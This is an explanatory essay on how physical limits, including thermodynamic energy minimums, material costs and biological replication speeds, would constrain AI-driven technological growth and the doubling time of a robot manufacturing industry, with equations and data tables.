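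Benjamin Jones cites GNoME, an AI tool that identifies possible new materials, as potentially transformative. Before a predicted material can lead to a cheaper motor, though, someone has to make it, measure its properties and find a way to produce it in bulk. Similarly, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its developers a Nobel Prize for solving an important part of drug design, but Jones argues that it hasn't sped up drug design as a whole by very much on its own.

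Robot control software improved rapidly in 2026, which is more encouraging. But much of that progress came from general language models and was shown in simulations, so it resembles the results in mathematics more than the development of a new gearbox. A better test would be whether companies that use AI researchers complete more rounds of designing, building and testing per year, and whether each round lowers the cost of their machines by more than before.

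## How much improvement is physically left?

Even the best AI researchers can't find a design that breaks the laws of physics. The idea production function doesn't include physical limits, which is why it gave an absurd result for chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same function to project that a decade of AI research could raise the technology level of the whole economy about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. Whether that is possible depends on how far current technology is from its physical limits.

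### Adding a ceiling

Let A_max be the highest technology level that physics allows. The simplest way to include it is to multiply the growth rate by the share of the distance that remains:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β) × (1 − A/A_max)

When A is far below the ceiling, the last factor is close to 1 and hardly affects growth. At half the ceiling, the same research produces half the percentage growth that the original equation predicts, and at 90% of the ceiling it produces a tenth. Technology keeps approaching A_max but never reaches it.

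Someone who measured research productivity near the ceiling would find that β had risen. Each 1% increase in A now lowers research productivity by

apparent β = β + A/(A_max − A)

| Technology level as a share of the ceiling | Apparent β if β is 1 | Apparent β if β is 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 3.11 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 4 | 6.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 12.1 |

So a ceiling is very hard to detect from past data. At 10% of A_max, only a little over three doublings are left, but the apparent β is only 0.1 too high, which is less than the uncertainty in any of the estimates for real technologies.

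*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a ceiling that slows growth sooner than the one in the equation above. It multiplies the growth rate by the share of doublings that remain, rather than the share of the distance that remains. If the ceiling is ten doublings above the starting point, then after five doublings research in *GATE* is half as productive as it would be without a ceiling, while in the equation above it is only 3% less productive. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between technologies.

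For an industry of robots building robots, a ceiling on A sets a minimum doubling time. If the industry initially doubles every 12 months and designs can improve at most tenfold, the doubling time can't fall below about five weeks. If β is 1, A reaches half the ceiling after 5.2 doublings of the stock, compared with 4.6 to reach the same level without a ceiling. It reaches 90% of the ceiling after 8 doublings, compared with 6.3. After that, the industry grows at a nearly constant rate until it runs short of energy or materials.

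### Energy efficiency

The limit on improvement is easiest to find for energy use, because thermodynamics sets the minimum energy a chemical change requires. *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (Jamison, Kramer and colleagues, 2015) compared this minimum with the energy American steel mills used in 2010. It also estimated how much energy the mills would need if every promising technology then in development worked. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) did the same for aluminum.

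The table gives their figures in trillions of British thermal units (Btu) a year. In the last column, the technology level is output per unit of energy, and the thermodynamic minimum sets the ceiling.

| Process | Used in 2010 | With technologies in development | Thermodynamic minimum | Largest possible improvement | Added to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole steel industry | 999 | 609 | 381 | 2.6-fold | 0.6 |
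| Blast furnaces | 337 | 281 | 250 | 1.3-fold | 2.9 |
| Melting scrap steel | 101 | 67 | 62 | 1.6-fold | 1.6 |
| Hot rolling of steel | 219 | 106 | 2 | 110-fold | 0.01 |
| Aluminum smelting | 24.9 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 2.5-fold | 0.7 |

Blast furnaces, which turn ore into iron, are already close to the physical limit on energy efficiency. They used about 13 gigajoules per tonne of molten iron, and the minimum is 9.8. Aluminum smelters have more room to improve. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* gives a minimum of 6.34 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminum, or 7.05 under realistic conditions, and reports that half the energy that goes into a smelting cell escapes as heat.

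An ideal hot rolling process that recovered all its heat would need almost no energy, because rolling changes the steel's shape and not its chemistry. That minimum is a misleading guide to the achievable savings, because no one knows how to build such a mill. The technologies in development would only halve the energy use.

The 2010 figures overstate the room for improvement somewhat, because American mills were running below capacity after the recession, which is inefficient. But Jamison and colleagues left out basic research and any technology without enough data, so the savings could be larger than their middle column implies. They also mention that steel companies typically spend less than 1% of their sales on R&D, so some of the remaining gap may exist because few people have tried to close it.

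Ammonia, the starting point for most fertilizer, has similar room for improvement to iron. Making a tonne of it from air and water takes at least the 18.6 or so gigajoules that burning it releases, and the best plants running on natural gas use about 28. Electric motors have even less room. A large industrial motor turns around 95% of its electricity into motion, so a perfect one would do only about 5% more work with the same electricity. In the ceiling equation, that adds 19 to β.

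Worldwide data are similar. *Regional patterns of global industrial energy demands* (Kerekeš, Burdack and colleagues, 2025) divides the energy that five heavy industries used in 2018 by the theoretical minimum needed to make their main products. The average ratio ranged from about 2 to 5.8 across 16 regions. Some of the high ratios come from products the study didn't model, and without metals other than iron the range is 1.8 to 4.4.

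Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues (2013), in *The Energy Required to Produce Materials*, asked whether the world could double its production of steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminum by 2050 while halving the energy this takes. That would require a 75% cut in energy per tonne. According to MIT News, they concluded that manufacturing could save only about 50%, partly because of thermodynamic limits. A 50% saving would double energy efficiency just once. *Industry 1.61803*, a paper on reducing the demand for materials, puts the possible saving lower, at 27% at most.

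Recycling would save much more energy than better furnaces, since melting pure scrap takes at least 1.3 gigajoules per tonne, compared with 8.6 for reducing and melting pure ore. But a fast-growing industry has hardly any scrap. If machines last ten years and production doubles every year, the machines that wear out this year amount to about a thousandth of this year's production, so the industry would have to make nearly all its metal from ore.

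### Cost and speed

These limits matter less for the robot doubling time, which depends mainly on how much machinery and time it takes to make more machinery, not on energy efficiency. *Industry 1.61803* puts coal and other energy at about a third of the cost of crude steel. If a steel mill cut its energy use by 62%, reaching the thermodynamic minimum, its costs would fall by only about a fifth. Nobody has calculated a thermodynamic minimum for the other two-thirds of the cost.

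The patent-based estimate of improvement in motors was 8.8% a year. Their energy efficiency could not rise that fast for long, but engineers can still make motors lighter, more powerful for their size, or cheaper to build.

Machining is even further from its limits. Gutowski and Sekulic (2011), in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Resources Used in Manufacturing Processes*, looked at a production line that machines car parts and found that the cutting itself took at most 14.8% of the electricity. The rest ran coolant pumps, hydraulics and other equipment that draws power whether or not the machine is cutting. They describe the energy per kilogram with a simple equation:

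energy per kilogram = idle power / processing rate + k

Here k is the energy the physical process needs, such as the work of cutting the metal. Most of the energy saving comes from working faster. Suppose a machine idles at 10 kilowatts and k is 1 megajoule per kilogram. The machine uses 37 megajoules per kilogram at 1 kilogram an hour, 4.6 at 10 kilograms an hour, and 1.4 at 100.

Working faster also shortens the doubling time directly. If the machine weighs 5 tonnes and processes 10 kilograms of metal an hour, it takes about three weeks to process its own weight. At 100 kilograms an hour, it would take about two days. If cutting takes 1 megajoule per kilogram, 50 kilowatts is enough to remove 180 kilograms an hour, so energy doesn't rule this out. In practice, the tool would overheat or wear out long before reaching that rate, but better materials and cooling could reduce those problems.

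Assembly has no sharp speed limit either, but the power required rises steeply with speed. To move a part the same distance in half the time, a robot arm needs four times the force and eight times the power. An arm working ten times as fast as a person would need a thousand times the power of one working at human speed, unless it were much lighter and moved parts over shorter distances. Robots that are still several times slower than people can get much faster before this becomes a serious obstacle.

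### The value of the materials

The value of a robot's materials is the usual candidate for a floor on its cost. Davidson and Hadshar put the production cost of a humanoid robot in 2025 at $30,000 to $150,000 and use $100,000 in their calculations. The table below gives an invented but plausible list of materials for a 60-kilogram robot, with rounded prices.

| Material | Weight | Price per kilogram | Value |
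|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | 25 kg | $3 | $75 |
| Steel | 15 kg | $1 | $15 |
| Copper | 5 kg | $10 | $50 |
| Plastics | 7 kg | $2 | $14 |
| Battery materials | 7 kg | $10 | $70 |
| Magnets | 1 kg | $80 | $80 |
| Total | 60 kg | | about $300 |

Going from $100,000 to $300 would be a 330-fold reduction, or 8.4 halvings. Starting from $30,000, it would take 6.6 halvings. Unitree's R1 sells for $5,900, which is closer to the cost of its materials. If it weighs about 25 kilograms and uses the same mix of materials, they are worth about $125, which leaves 5.6 halvings.

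The floor can drop because the price of aluminum includes miners' wages, the cost of smelters and the price of electricity, all of which would fall in an industry where robots do the mining and build the smelters. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for smelting 25 kilograms of aluminum costs about $19 today, and would cost $8 if smelters used the minimum energy physically required. Designers can also lower the floor by using less material. A robot half as heavy with the same mix of materials would have a floor of $150.

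A physical minimum calculated for one way of making something can be too high for another. Gutowski and Sekulic give the example of carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon atoms. An early process heated and compressed 45,000 kilograms of gas for each kilogram of nanotubes, then threw the gas away. Even with perfect equipment, this process would have needed at least 58 gigajoules per kilogram of nanotubes. Later versions recycled the gas and actually used about 32 gigajoules.

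But the price of robots will probably stay far above the value of their materials, as the price of cars has after more than a century of mass production. A 1,500-kilogram car that sells for $30,000 costs $20 per kilogram, perhaps ten times the value of its metal and plastic. At the same price per kilogram, a 60-kilogram robot would cost $1,200. Reaching that price from $100,000 would take 6.4 halvings, and reaching the floor would take two more.

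Precision parts are one reason for the gap. A gear for a robot joint may contain a dollar's worth of steel, but a machine has to remove the last fraction of a millimeter slowly, so the machine's cost and idle power are spread over very few kilograms. Chips are a more extreme case. Gutowski and Sekulic report that one step in making silicon pure enough for electronics takes about 1 gigajoule per kilogram, while ordinary processes such as melting and molding take 1 to 10 megajoules. The raw silicon in a robot's computer is worth almost nothing, and nearly all of the chip's cost comes from the factory that makes it.

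The humanoid robot is also the part of the industry with the most room to get cheaper. At $100,000 it costs about $1,700 per kilogram, while furnaces, trucks and buildings cost closer to what cars do per kilogram, or less. If heavy equipment costs $20 per kilogram and contains $2 worth of materials per kilogram, its cost can fall tenfold, or 3.3 halvings, before it equals the cost of the materials. So halving the cost of a robot eight times would halve the doubling time far fewer than eight times unless materials also became much cheaper.

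### Fast replicators in nature

Davidson and Hadshar use biology instead of material costs to estimate how fast robots could eventually double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build complicated machines, so Davidson and Hadshar look at organisms that have brains and can react to what they sense. Fruit fly populations can double within days in ideal conditions. Rats are stronger and more intelligent, and their populations can double in about six weeks. Physics therefore allows complicated things to copy themselves in days or weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as a reasonable limit for robots.

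They also explain that smaller objects replicate faster because having more surface for their volume lets them take in more material for their weight. They therefore expect later generations of machines to become smaller and eventually to work at the scale of molecules.

The argument shows that self-replication doesn't have to take years, but it's a much weaker guide to factories. A fruit fly feeds on yeast and rotting fruit, in which other organisms have already made the sugars, fats and proteins it needs. The industrial equivalent is a factory that receives finished motors, chips and batteries and only has to assemble them. That factory could double its number of robots very quickly, but the wider industry would still have to expand the mines, smelters and chip plants that supply the factory.

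Plants are a better comparison because they live on sunlight, air, water and minerals. Some duckweeds, small plants that float on ponds, double in about two days. This answers much of the objection about food, but duckweed has no brain and can only build more duckweed.

Living things work at moderate temperatures and consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which are available almost everywhere, whereas steelmaking requires concentrated ore and heating iron to over 1,500°C. Humans are the only species that makes steel and computer chips, and human populations have taken around 20 years to double even when they grew fastest. That doubling time is too pessimistic for robots, because they don't need a childhood and can start work with a copy of another robot's software. But it shows that the answer depends heavily on which animal we compare robots to.

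Robots could avoid the problem with steel if they used materials closer to those of living things. But that would be a different technology from today's factories, and nobody has estimated β for it. Rats show that a solution exists, but not how much research it would take to find one. Evolution needed more than three billion years and an enormous number of failed variants. AI researchers could search much more intelligently and study existing organisms. But biologists have studied bacteria for well over a century and still can't design a comparable organism from scratch.

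The model of robots building robots gives a rough idea of the effort needed to shorten the doubling time. Cutting it from 12 months to six weeks takes a little over three halvings. The stock of machines has to double about 6 times before designs are that good if β is 1, and about 13 times if β is 3.1. Getting to two days, similar to a fruit fly's doubling time, takes 7.5 halvings, or 15 doublings of the stock if β is 1 and 31 if it is 3.1. A ceiling on A would raise all these numbers.

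### Does Earth have enough room?

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the planet wouldn't fill up with machines before designs become that good. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots that each use as much energy as a human body. Companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids at the time of writing, so the number could grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. Using learning rates from other industries, they estimate that after that much growth, doubling times would have fallen to a few days in their conservative case and a few hours in their middle one. In the aggressive case, the formula gives less than a second.

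But 100,000 humanoids is a misleading starting point. The number of humanoids could grow a billionfold only because there are so few now, and the furnaces, trucks and power stations that make up most of the industry can't multiply that much. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they leave out this other equipment and that it could slow growth.

The world already uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. The same 5% of sunlight is 10,000 trillion watts, or 500 times as much. If energy use grows in line with the stock of machines, the world economy can double only about 9 times from today's size. If the limit is instead 1% of sunlight, which *GATE* uses as its cap on energy for computing, the economy can double fewer than 7 times.

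| β | Doubling time after 9 doublings, starting from 12 months | Doubling time after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 days | 16 minutes |
| 3.1 | 2.6 months | 2.3 days |
| 7.2 | 5.6 months | 4 weeks |

If β is around 3, 30 doublings are enough to reach the speed of a fruit fly, as the right-hand column shows and Davidson and Hadshar also conclude. Nine doublings wouldn't be enough to reach even the speed of a rat. A thousandfold jump in research would be worth about ten extra doublings, but only about one if experiments are scarce. With all ten, an industry with a β of 3.1 could reach a doubling time of about two weeks before it ran out of sunlight. More efficient machines would also leave room for more doublings, and so would moving industry into space.
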